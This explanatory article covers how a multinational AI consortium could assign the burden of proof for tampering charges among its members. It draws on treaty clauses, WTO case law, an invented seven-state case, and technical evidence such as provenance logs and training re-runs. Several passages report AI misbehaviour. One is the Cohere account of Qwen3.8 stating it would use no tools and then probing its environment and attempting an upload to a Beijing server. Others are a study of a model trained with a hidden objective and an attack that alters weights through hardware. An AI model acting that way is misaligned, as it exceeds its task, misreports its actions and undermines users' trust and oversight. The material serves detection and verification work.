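# Burden of proof and evidentiary standards for tampering allegations in a multinational AI consortium

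## Joint AI projects and the charge that a member has tampered with the model

In a multinational AI consortium, several states pool money, computers, data and researchers to train an AI model together. The members share the result, and no single member controls every step of making it. This can lead to an unusual kind of dispute, in which one member believes that another has secretly altered the model, perhaps so that it gives poor answers on some subject or favours one government's view. Tampering here means a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its training data, its code or the hardware it runs on.

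A charge of tampering is easy to make but hard to settle, because the accused state probably holds most of the evidence and an honest mistake in training can look much like sabotage. The members also have to go on working together whatever the outcome. A consortium therefore needs rules on who must prove what, how strong the proof must be, who may examine the evidence, and what consequences a mistaken accuser faces. States have only begun to plan projects of this kind, so the rules have to come largely from older fields in which governments accuse one another of hidden breaches.

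### Two designs for a joint project

The nearest real example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's launch statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. The Lebanese news site Libnanews reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, some of it in computing time and engineering help. The partners include the American chip maker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits. The states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, which would keep about 11,400 processors running around the clock.

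The states behind EFAI are preparing a public consortium, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) under EU law, to hold the pooled computing time. The laboratory itself will be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder, and it will hire the researchers, choose the projects and share out the computing time. Libnanews notes that the launch document does not specify which sites will supply the computing hours, how the states will divide them, or under what licences the laboratory will publish its models. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI may never train one large shared model, since its stated interests are models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation.

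*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published a year earlier, proposes a more ambitious design. It is meant for "AI bridge powers", countries with real strength in AI but not enough to keep up with the United States and China on their own. The paper argues that unless these countries build a frontier model jointly, they must either depend on foreign models or fall behind. Their partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, with further computing spread across member countries. Members would contribute money, machines, data or people. Appointed managers would run the project with considerable freedom under the states' oversight, to avoid the slow consensus that has hampered some earlier joint ventures.

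Abecassis and colleagues consider manipulation only by outsiders. They advise the partnership to rent as little computing as possible from foreign providers, partly because a provider could use its physical access to the machines to plant vulnerabilities or manipulate the model's behaviour. A member state that hosts part of the training has the same access, but the Blueprint does not address tampering by a host member.

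### Where members can touch the model

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine what the model produces from a given input. To train the model, engineers start with more or less random weights, feed in examples, measure how far the output differs from the target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the difference. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

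Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general collection. Developers may then continue training it on a smaller collection from fields they care about. Finally, they tune its behaviour with examples of good answers and with scores that reward better ones. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a flaw introduced early can persist in every model built from them.

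During each stage the engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one point in training. They do so mainly to avoid losing weeks of work when a machine fails. In a consortium the checkpoint has a second use: it is the object that one member hands to the next. A careful consortium would also keep a provenance record, meaning signed logs and digital fingerprints that show what data, code and checkpoints the engineers used, when, and who used them. (A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.)

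Member-state staff can reach the model at several points. People who collect, clean or label data decide what goes into it, and Abecassis and colleagues want members to pool this kind of work. Engineers at the joint laboratory write the training code. Technicians at a national computing centre run the machines, and some of them can read and overwrite whatever is stored there. Other staff move checkpoints between sites.

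Federated learning makes outside checking harder still. In this method, each country's computing centre trains on its own data and contributes to a shared training process, while keeping full control of its data and machines. Abecassis and colleagues point with approval to work on it by GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol. This control is attractive for privacy and sovereignty, but it makes suspected tampering much harder to investigate, because the data that would settle the matter never leaves the suspected member's centre.

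### What existing joint projects do about disputes

States have run large scientific projects together for seventy years, and two of their treaties show the terms a consortium would have if it copied an existing clause.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, operates under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under Article XI, a dispute between members about the interpretation or application of the Convention goes first to the Council, where every member state has a seat, for informal help in reaching a settlement ("good offices"). If that fails, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court in The Hague, unless the members concerned agree on another route. The ICJ would follow its own practices on proof.

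Article XIII sets out a much shorter procedure, under which a member that fails to fulfil its obligations ceases to be a member if two-thirds of all member states so decide. The article requires no hearing and no finding by an expert, and nothing in the Convention bars the accused state from voting. In a consortium of seven under the same rule, five votes would be enough to expel a member, so the accused would need the support of two others to stay. The outcome might depend more on its alliances than on whether it had tampered with the model.

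ITER is the experimental fusion reactor that China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the European atomic energy community) are building in southern France. Article 25 of its founding agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) is wider than CERN's dispute clause and covers any issue arising "out of or in connection with" the agreement. The parties must first consult. If that fails, either may ask the Chair of the Council to mediate, or another Council member if the Chair comes from one of the disputing parties. The mediation meeting must open within 30 days of the request and end within 60 days after that, and the mediator issues a report with a recommendation. Any further procedure requires the parties' consent, and they are free to choose its form, including arbitration, according to the ITER Organization's *Settlement of disputes*. An accused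 member that dislikes the mediator's report can therefore decline to go further.

The ITER clause covers almost any dispute, but CERN's covers only disputes about the Convention, so a member alleging tampering would have to point to a duty under the Convention that the other side broke. The Convention does not ban sabotage. The closest provision is Article VI, which bars staff from taking instructions from any government and members from trying to influence staff, so a state that ordered an employee to spoil an experiment would at least have broken that article. A consortium that uses a CERN-style clause should expressly ban tampering in its treaty.

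Neither treaty gives an accuser much help in getting evidence. CERN's members may withhold information if they consider that sharing it would harm their security, and under Article 20 of the ITER agreement no member has to transfer technology against its own export-control laws. ITER does have an independent assessor with full access to staff, books and records, but the assessor's task is to judge whether the organisation is well managed. Article 14 of the agreement is more relevant because it requires the organisation to observe the host state's laws on protection from "acts of malevolence", though this works badly when the suspect is the host state rather than an intruder.

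The EDIC is harder to compare with these two because the seven EFAI states are still setting theirs up and have no statutes yet. An EDIC exists under EU law, so its members are already subject to common courts, unlike the members of ITER. Which court would hear a charge of tampering, and under what rules of evidence, will depend on the general EU rules for such bodies and on the statutes, which the founders still have time to draft with such charges in mind.

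None of these sources establishes who must prove tampering. The CERN Convention and Article 25 of the ITER agreement contain no rule on proof. The Blueprint does not discuss disputes between members, and Libnanews' account of the EFAI launch mentions no procedure for them. The omission is understandable in the older treaties. The one breach that CERN's Convention penalizes automatically is unpaid contributions. A member more than two years' dues in arrears loses its vote, and an accountant can easily verify the arrears. Tampering is harder to prove because the offender tries to hide it and it may leave no clear mark.

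### The running case

In an invented example, seven states, A to G, train a model together in three stages at different national computing centres. They are not the seven states of EFAI, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Host | Work | State of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, 90 days | C and D | General text | Complete |
| Specialist training, 30 days | B | Smaller collection on energy, law and medicine | Complete |
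| Final tuning, 20 days | E | Examples and scores for good answers | About to start |

The joint laboratory holds the checkpoints from the start and end of B's stage. B's national computing centre also saved a checkpoint each day and keeps these, with the full logs, on its own machines. Forty people could change files on those machines during the stage: 26 employees of the centre, 10 staff of the joint laboratory, and 4 engineers from the company that supplied the hardware.

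Before final tuning begins, A's testers try the model on 400 questions about the safe operation of A's electricity grid. The checkpoint that went into B's stage gets 352 right (88 percent), and the checkpoint that came out gets 248 (62 percent). On other subjects the two score about the same. A, which buys part of its electricity from B, accuses B of tampering. B replies that the drop is a training fault. It says the specialist collection contained very little about A's grid, and models often lose some of what they learned earlier when training moves to new material. A answers that the collection had just as little about the grids of C and D, yet the model still does well on those.

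A drop of 26 points over 400 questions is far too large to be chance in the choice of questions, so something happened during those 30 days. But B's account also explains the drop, though less neatly, and B's interest in selling electricity is only a motive. A also has the advantage that the trouble arose at one site in a known month. With federated learning, it could have come from any of seven sites at any time.

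### Three facts that A has to establish

A's accusation that "B tampered with our model" contains three claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

The first fact A must prove is that someone altered the model. Every training step changes the weights, so A must show a deliberate departure from what the members had authorised. A mislabelled file or a faulty chip would not be enough. A poor choice of data would not be enough either if the members had approved it, even if A now regrets it.

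The second fact is that a particular person, or at least a particular group, did it. In the running case, forty people had the means. A thief with a stolen password could also have done it, as could an outside hacker who wanted to turn the members against each other. B will certainly point out that A's own people supplied some of the data.

The third fact is that a state is responsible. International law generally holds a state responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, and for what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control. An employee of B's national computing centre may well count as an official. But if the consortium copies CERN's rule on staff independence, or treats its staff as international civil servants as the ITER Organization does, then a researcher at the joint laboratory who holds B's passport is formally no state's agent,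 and A must show that B's government gave the order. EFAI's two-layer structure would make the link to the state less direct, since the researcher would work for a company whose shareholder is a consortium to which the accused state belongs. The link is weaker still for an engineer on loan from a private partner.

Attribution means establishing who altered the model and which state is responsible. It is best treated separately from proof of the alteration itself, because the remedies differ. Once the members are satisfied that someone altered the model, they can go back to the checkpoint from before B's stage and repeat the 30 days elsewhere, without blaming anyone. If they can also identify the person, the laboratory can dismiss him. Only a penalty against B requires proof that B is responsible. If a consortium demands proof of all three facts before it acts, the damaged model will stay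 in use while members argue over who is responsible.

Doubt also accumulates when a charge depends on several facts. Suppose the evidence makes it 75 percent likely that someone tampered with the model; 75 percent likely, if so, that it was an employee of B's centre; and 75 percent likely, if both are true, that the employee acted for B's government. The chance that all three are true is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent, so B is more likely than not to be innocent of the full charge. A panel using a more-likely-than-not standard could still condemn B if it judged each fact separately, but not if it judged the charge as a whole. The rules should specify in advance which approach the panel must take.

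### Burden, standard and the two ways of being wrong

The evidence will usually be incomplete, so the outcome may depend on the burden of proof, which determines which party loses if a fact stays unproved. Suppose B's logs show that someone replaced a data file on the eleventh day, and nobody can establish whether it was a mistake or sabotage. A's allegation fails if A bears the burden, but succeeds on the same facts if B must prove that the replacement was a mistake. The burden of production is a narrower duty to put forward evidence on a point, and it can shift between the parties during a case. After A produces its test results, B may have to produce its logs, but if A bears the burden of proof, it would still lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

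The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. It might be "more likely than not", close to certainty, or somewhere in between. If the panel is 70 percent sure of the whole charge, A wins under the lowest of these standards and loses under the highest. A consortium has to choose the burden and the standard separately. The World Trade Organization, the ICJ and the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites have made these choices in different ways.

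Whatever the members choose, they will sometimes be wrong, in one of two ways. The first is to condemn an innocent member. B then loses its standing and perhaps its seat, the others lose B's machines, and every remaining state learns that hosting a training stage is dangerous. The real cause also goes unrepaired. If a bad data mixture spoiled the answers about A's grid, it will spoil something else next time. The members may also discard good work at great expense. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, though they advise treating these figures with caution.

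The members may also fail to find B guilty when it did tamper with the model. The altered model then goes through final tuning and into use, possibly in the control rooms of A's grid operator. B learns that it can tamper without penalty. A, whose charge was correct, concludes that complaining is useless and may prefer to leave, or to retaliate quietly when its own turn comes to host.

For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard of proof results in fewer innocent members being found guilty but more guilty ones being cleared. The members can reduce both errors only by getting better evidence.

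## What technical evidence can show about tampering

Investigators can use four kinds of technical evidence, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest: provenance records, a repeat of part of the training, analysis of the weights, and tests of the model's behaviour. The stronger kinds are generally harder to obtain. Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour in an afternoon, but a provenance record is useful only if someone set it up before the alleged tampering. In the running case, A has only behavioural evidence, from its 400 questions, and most of what it would need for a stronger case is on B's machines.

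All four bear mainly on whether someone altered the model, though provenance records can also help identify who did. None of them shows that a government ordered the change. Investigators need messages, payments and witnesses to establish that.

### Provenance records

A provenance record depends on digital fingerprints, which are reliable because in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Suppose the seven members approve a specialist collection of 50,000 files, and the joint laboratory stores the fingerprint of each. B's centre recomputes each fingerprint as the training software loads the file. If a fingerprint no longer matches, the file changed between approval and use, and the access log should show which account last wrote to it and when.

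The log needs protection too, since a technician who can overwrite a data file can probably overwrite a log entry. The usual remedy is to include in each entry the fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing one entry breaks all the later ones. B could still rewrite the whole chain, but if it sends the latest fingerprint to the other six members every evening, a rewritten chain will not match the fingerprints they already hold.

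In the running case, B's logs exist only on its own machines, so if they show no tampering, A will argue that B altered them. This hurts B if it is innocent, and it gives any host a good reason to want its logs copied elsewhere from the first day.

Forty people had access, but a protected record could trace the change to a single account. Even if someone else might have used that account with a stolen password, investigators can then check who was in the building and which computer the session came from. The record also helps show that the change was deliberate, which is the hardest part of the first fact to prove. If the replacement file breaks off halfway, someone probably made a mistake copying it. If it is complete, plausible and wrong only about A's grid, it is hard to believe the change was an accident.

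Keeping daily copies of a model is inexpensive. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so 30 daily copies take up 12 terabytes. Copies from which training can resume are several times larger because they include the training software's running figures, but storing them still takes only a tiny part of the budget. The difficulty is organisational, because seven governments have to agree on what to log and engineers have to log it even when they are in a hurry.

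Even a perfect record can show only that B used the files the members approved, not that those files were sound when they arrived. If someone at another centre corrupted the data before the members approved it, every fingerprint in B's log will still match the approved files.

The hardware is another gap. In October 2026 the American security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change a model's answers by using the machine it runs on to alter its weights while it is in use, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one demonstration the researchers greatly raised the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another the model advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. An attacker needs a particular kind of network access, and certain security settings have to be off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the work contained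 nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible.

An attack of this kind can leave the stored file unchanged. The file's fingerprint still matches, so an investigator who compares only files would clear the model while users keep getting bad answers. A should therefore repeat its 400 questions on machines at another site before accusing anyone. If the score rises from 62 percent to 88, the fault lies in the machines A used for testing, and B did not cause the low score.

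### Re-running part of the training

Training is a long calculation that other people can repeat. If they use the same starting checkpoint, code, and random numbers, and the same data in the same order, they should get the same weights. If they do not, the records leave out something that happened.

Investigators rarely need to repeat a whole stage. B's centre has a checkpoint for each of the 30 days, and the testers can put the 400 questions to all of them for very little money. If the score falls gradually from 88 percent to 62, B's account of gradual forgetting becomes more plausible. If it stays near 87 for ten days and then falls to 64 on the eleventh, the investigators know which day to repeat, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the stage. If they had to choose days at random, repeating three of the 30 would include the right one only 10 percent of the time.

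They should repeat that day twice, once with the files listed in B's records to check whether the records are complete, and once with the files the members approved to check whether the drop has an innocent cause.

| With B's recorded files | With the approved files | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights as B's checkpoint | Score falls again | The approved data or settings caused the drop |
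| Same weights as B's checkpoint | Score holds | B's files differed from the approved ones |
| Different weights | Score holds | An unrecorded step, or faulty or altered hardware |
| Different weights | Score falls again | Incomplete records, but probably an innocent drop |

The result in the top row would almost settle the case in B's favour. Either result in the two middle rows would show that B's stage departed from what the members had authorised, but a careless technician could produce either one, and a re-run does not identify who caused the departure.

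B could hand over doctored daily checkpoints, but a re-run also gives some protection against this. The laboratory already holds the checkpoints from the start and end of the stage, so B would need to invent a series that connects them, with each day's weights following from the previous day's by the recorded training. Investigators who repeat several days of training would probably notice a break in the series. They would have to choose the days themselves, and B should not know the choice in advance.

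The comparison is less simple than the table suggests, because computers round their numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors add many numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, so two runs can produce different results even if nobody tampered with either.

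Identical runs can give different results even when a finished model is only answering questions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the American company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote parts of the software so that the order of the arithmetic no longer depended on how busy the server was, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds to do work that had taken the original 26.

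*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports training runs that were repeated exactly across three types of Nvidia processor. The trainer calculated at higher precision than the result required, rounded at fixed points, and passed the close rounding decisions to the checker. The larger model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights. A model with 200 billion weights would be about 1,700 times bigger, and the method has not been shown to work at that size, where thousands of processors share each step.

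If exact repetition is too expensive, the investigators can run the same day of untampered training several times and measure how much the results vary. A difference well beyond that range counts as a mismatch. This method misses changes smaller than the normal variation. Before training begins, the members also have to choose settings that allow a fair repeat, because nobody can add them afterwards.

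### Analysing the weights

When the records are missing and nobody can repeat the training, investigators can still examine the weights. The crudest analysis measures how far each weight moved. Under the most common training methods, one step changes a weight by no more than roughly a fixed amount, which the engineers set. If that amount is 0.00001 and B's centre ran 2,000 steps on the eleventh day, no weight should have moved by much more than 0.02. The recorded training could not have moved a group of weights by 0.5. This check takes almost no computation and needs only two checkpoints and the training settings.

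A check that finds nothing odd is much less informative than one that finds an anomaly. Training on bad data also changes the weights in ordinary steps, so the check can expose a direct edit to the weight file but provides little evidence about the training data.

Analysts can also measure how closely two models resemble each other. In July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI published a paper reporting an "extraordinary correlation" between a Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's instead of training it from scratch. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei said the model was its own work and not based on further training of anyone else's. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI, and Alibaba did not immediately comment.

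A correlation of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing how much unrelated models resemble each other, since many developers use similar designs and overlapping data. A consortium can interpret it more easily because it knows which checkpoint descends from which and can compare B's stage with the honest stages at C and D. But the method contributes little to attribution, as the Huawei affair shows. Even if HonestAGI was right about the weights, the weights could not show who at Huawei had made the decision or whether the managers knew.

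The most ambitious form of analysis is working out what particular groups of weights do. It requires scarce specialists, though AI may make it cheaper. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a recent paper described by Willison (2026), found that leading models can interpret and even modify another model's raw weights when given them as text. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, got a much smaller model to do one of the paper's examples on his laptop. A list of 200 billion weights is far too long to give a model this way, so a tribunal can't yet use the method, but the finding is a reason to expect better tools.

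### Testing the model's behaviour

Most accusations will begin with behavioural tests. These require few resources and no cooperation from the accused, and they measure what the members care about. A's comparison is fairly good because it covers the checkpoints before and after B's stage and uses other subjects as a control.

A could easily improve its evidence by testing more subjects. B blames forgetting, which should also affect other subjects that the specialist collection hardly covered. A has cited the grids of C and D, but two subjects are a small sample. B's explanation becomes much more convincing if scores fall sharply on twelve of thirty thinly covered subjects, and strained if they fall only on A's grid. Somebody other than A should write the questions, and do so before seeing any results. With a 5 percent false alarm rate on each subject, a tester who tries twenty unrelated subjects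 has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm on a sound model, and could then report only that result.

The main weakness of these tests is that a bad answer has many possible causes, and investigators cannot tell from the score whether an employee caused it deliberately or by mistake. The tests may also miss some planted behaviour, so a clean result cannot prove that a model is sound.

Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors detect problems that were planted deliberately. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever the automated scoring system used in its training would rate highly, even where that system was known to be wrong. Four teams who did not know the aim then examined the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it,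 and the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

One exercise with four teams cannot give a reliable success rate. It still suggests fairly clearly that a consortium member who has only the finished model could miss tampering, because the team that failed had the same limited access. The exercise also used a single model, which did have a hidden aim, so it provides no false alarm rate, the figure an innocent host most needs.

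Anthropic, the American company where much of this work took place, later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent traced the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts, and that the figure rose to 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what is now possible. Such tests are at least cheap enough to repeat many times.

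### The dispute over Alibaba's Qwen model

A public dispute in October 2026 depended almost entirely on behavioural evidence. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere announced in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest models, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. The model is open-weight, which means that Alibaba publishes the weights and anyone can run it on their own machines. Companies and government contractors often choose such models because they expect their data to stay on their premises.

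The incident occurred on Friday 23 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Cohere was running Qwen3.8 through a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work, and the task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Nothing left Cohere's test environment because it had no internet connection.

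Cohere put the rate of attempts at fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports Cohere's explanation that this might still matter because a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote an ordinary detection rule.

That clean repeat is weak evidence for either side. A tester needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing an event this rare at least once, and a 400-question test would catch it less than half a percent of the time.

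To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. Constantin reports that 23 to 36 percent of the completions targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 percent to 92 percent. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 percent to 23 percent, and an Alibaba file service led that list.

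Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arises by itself. This objection is sound for the follow-up tests. A model that has read thousands of network commands will finish one if someone starts it, so the 92 percent figure describes what follows a particular opening and does not measure how often a model would write that opening. The objection does not apply to the original upload attempt, which Cohere maintains happened without such help.

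When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces of its tests on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, with a script for reproducing the behaviour. One researcher who had been sceptical examined the traces and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

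The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* sets out a fairly ordinary explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by habit. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that his company's models had picked up odd habits too and that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation." Most outside researchers quoted in the press favoured this explanation.

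Alibaba might have settled the matter, but the early coverage includes no response from the company. Reuters could not reach it outside business hours, and neither Cohere's post nor the report by the technology site TechCrunch, which much of the other coverage relied on, includes one. The lack of a response in the first day or two hardly counts as an admission.

Cohere sells "sovereign" AI to governments and competes with free models like Qwen, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* points out, so it gains if officials grow nervous about Chinese models. That is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but it does not make the evidence false. Cohere was right to respond to the suspicion by publishing the traces.

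Intent was not proved because habit and deliberate design would leave the same traces. Cohere offered both explanations and conceded that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say which is right. The useful evidence would be Alibaba's record of its practice environments, but outsiders have little hope of seeing it. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which centred on the earlier Qwen 3, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Such secrecy has become more common, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, with training data disclosed for nearly 80 percent of popular open models in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that this kind of opacity should make organisations cautious, since a model might "phone home" without their knowing.

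The suspicion in the Qwen affair was of a concealed function, which is not quite tampering, because Alibaba owns the model and can authorise any change to it. Unlike Cohere, a consortium would have a list of what its members had approved and a provenance record it could search for the Beijing address. If the address appeared in 4,000 approved practice tasks, the habit explanation would be nearly certain. If it appeared nowhere in the record, the members would have good reason to look at who had been able to add it.

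### How much one alarm is worth

Suppose the members find a good test, one that catches 90 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 5 percent of untampered ones. If it flags the model from B's stage, the probability that the model was altered also depends on how rare tampering is. A would be wrong, possibly by a wide margin, to argue that because the test is 95 percent accurate, B's model is 95 percent certain to have been altered.

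When tampering is rare, a model flagged by a good test can still be more likely sound than tampered with. For example, if 100 of 10,000 models have been tampered with, a test that catches 90 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones will flag 90 tampered models and 495 sound ones. Only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged models have been tampered with.

Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90 percent of tampered models and 5 percent of sound ones. An alarm is then 18 times as likely from a tampered model as from a sound one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by 18. If the odds start at 1 to 99, one alarm raises them to 18 to 99, or about 15 percent. A second raises them to 324 to 99, or about 77 percent, and a third raises the probability to about 98 percent. The standard of proof determines which of these is high enough for a finding of tampering.

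The probability of tampering assumed before the test matters as much as the test itself, and the members will not agree on it. Member A may think that member B had a strong motive to tamper with the model, while B considers the idea absurd.

| Chance of tampering before the test | After one alarm | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 24 percent | 85 percent |
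| 1 percent | 15 percent | 77 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent | 67 percent | 97 percent | 99.8 percent |

After one alarm, a member who began at 10 percent thinks B is probably guilty, while a member who began at 0.1 percent thinks the charge is nearly baseless, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. Three independent alarms bring even these two members' estimates fairly close together, which is a good reason to collect more evidence before anyone votes. Joint AI projects have no history of tampering from which to estimate a true rate, so the 1 percent used here is only illustrative.

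The test's own error rates are uncertain as well. To measure the false alarm rate, the laboratory has to run the test on models known to be sound, and large models are expensive. If it tests 20 sound models and the test flags one, the observed rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fraction of 1 percent to about 25 percent. If the true rate were 25 percent, one alarm would raise the chance of tampering from 1 percent to only 3.5 percent. The laboratory could use many small models instead, but it would then have to assume that the test behaves the same way on a large one.

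### Why repeated tests are rarely independent

The rise from 15 percent to 98 percent depends on the tests being independent. Here, two tests are independent if a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the other no more likely when the model is sound, and detection by one makes detection by the other no more likely when the model has been tampered with. Most pairs of tests that a consortium would run do not meet that condition.

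Suppose B is right and the model forgot what it knew about A's grid. If A wrote a second set of 400 questions on the subject, and then a third, the model would do badly on those too. A would have three alarms with the same innocent cause, and a hundred more sets would also raise the alarm. The extra questions would only confirm that the model is bad on A's grid, which nobody disputes.

A second alarm is much weaker evidence of tampering when the two tests are related. Suppose the second test goes off for 80 percent of the sound models that set off the first, and for 90 percent of the tampered ones. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of tampering by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, instead of 18. The probability of tampering rises from about 15 percent to 17 percent, whereas it would have risen to 77 percent if the tests were independent.

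Tests can share a cause in less obvious ways. Two laboratories may use the same published question set or the same scoring software. They may both receive the checkpoint from a server that corrupted it, or rely on AI auditors built on the same underlying model. Once the first alarm is public, the people running the second test also know what they are expected to find. News coverage can mislead in the same way. A reader who saw the Qwen story on half a dozen sites might have taken each report as a separate confirmation, though all of them were based on Cohere's logs.

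Clean results can also share a cause. If question sets cannot detect a particular kind of change, ten clean sets provide little more evidence than one, and B should not present them as ten independent findings of no tampering.

Different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent, because they tend to fail for different reasons. Forgetting lowers the score on A's questions but does not alter a file's fingerprint. A rounding difference can change the result of a re-run, but it does not make a model worse on only one country's grid. A would therefore strengthen its case more by requesting the files from the day the score fell and having someone repeat that day's training than by spending money on another 400 questions.

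## Who must prove what, and what follows from withholding evidence

In the running case, A asks B for the full logs of its 30-day stage. B sends a summary for each day, listing the files its centre loaded and the number of training steps. B also states that nobody made an unauthorised change. It refuses to send the raw logs because the machines also do work for B's defence ministry, and the logs would show when and for how long. It has not sent the daily checkpoints either.

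The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the most developed practice on this problem. When one member accuses another of breaking a trade agreement, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case. Until 2019, the losing side could appeal on points of law to a standing court called the Appellate Body. The trade treaties contain no rules on the burden of proof. Kim (2007), in *Burden of Proof and the Prima Facie Case*, traces how the panels and the Appellate Body developed these rules case by case.

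### The WTO rule

In 1995 the United States limited imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India. A textiles agreement allowed temporary limits if imports seriously damaged a domestic industry or threatened to. India challenged the limits before a trade panel and won, but appealed because it objected to the panel's reasoning about the burden of proof. It argued that the limits were an exception to the normal rules of trade, so the United States should have had to justify them from the start.

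In *United States – Measure Affecting Imports of Woven Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), the WTO Appellate Body held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, whether that party is the complainant or the defendant. It doubted that any court could work if "the mere assertion of a claim might amount to proof".

The complainant must first present evidence and legal argument. If these are enough to raise a presumption that the claim is true, the complainant has a prima facie case and will win unless the defendant produces enough evidence to rebut the presumption. In India's dispute with the United States, the Appellate Body upheld India's victory because India had made a prima facie case and the United States had failed to rebut it. It declined to say how much evidence raises a presumption, since this varies with the rule and the facts.

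A defendant who relies on a limited exception to a rule, which lawyers call an affirmative defence, has to prove that the exception applies. B's explanation that the model lost what it had learned about A's grid is only a denial, so B does not have to prove it. But suppose B admitted that its staff replaced a data file and said the other members had approved the change. B should then have to prove the approval, because it can easily produce a signed decision, while A would have to show that no such decision exists anywhere. Since tampering means an unauthorised change, a strict panel might still require A to prove that the change was not approved, so the treaty should state that approval is a defence.

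In the beef hormones case, the panel got the order of proof wrong. The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. The panel held that the Communities had to justify the ban because it departed from international standards. It relied partly on the treaty's wording, since many provisions begin "Members shall ensure that".

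In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body reversed that ruling. It saw no logical connection between a duty to ensure something and the burden of proof in a later dispute. It also held that a state's choice to depart from an international standard did not justify a special burden of proof, which might often amount to a penalty. For each provision, the panel should have decided whether the United States and Canada had made a prima facie case before requiring the Europeans to answer.

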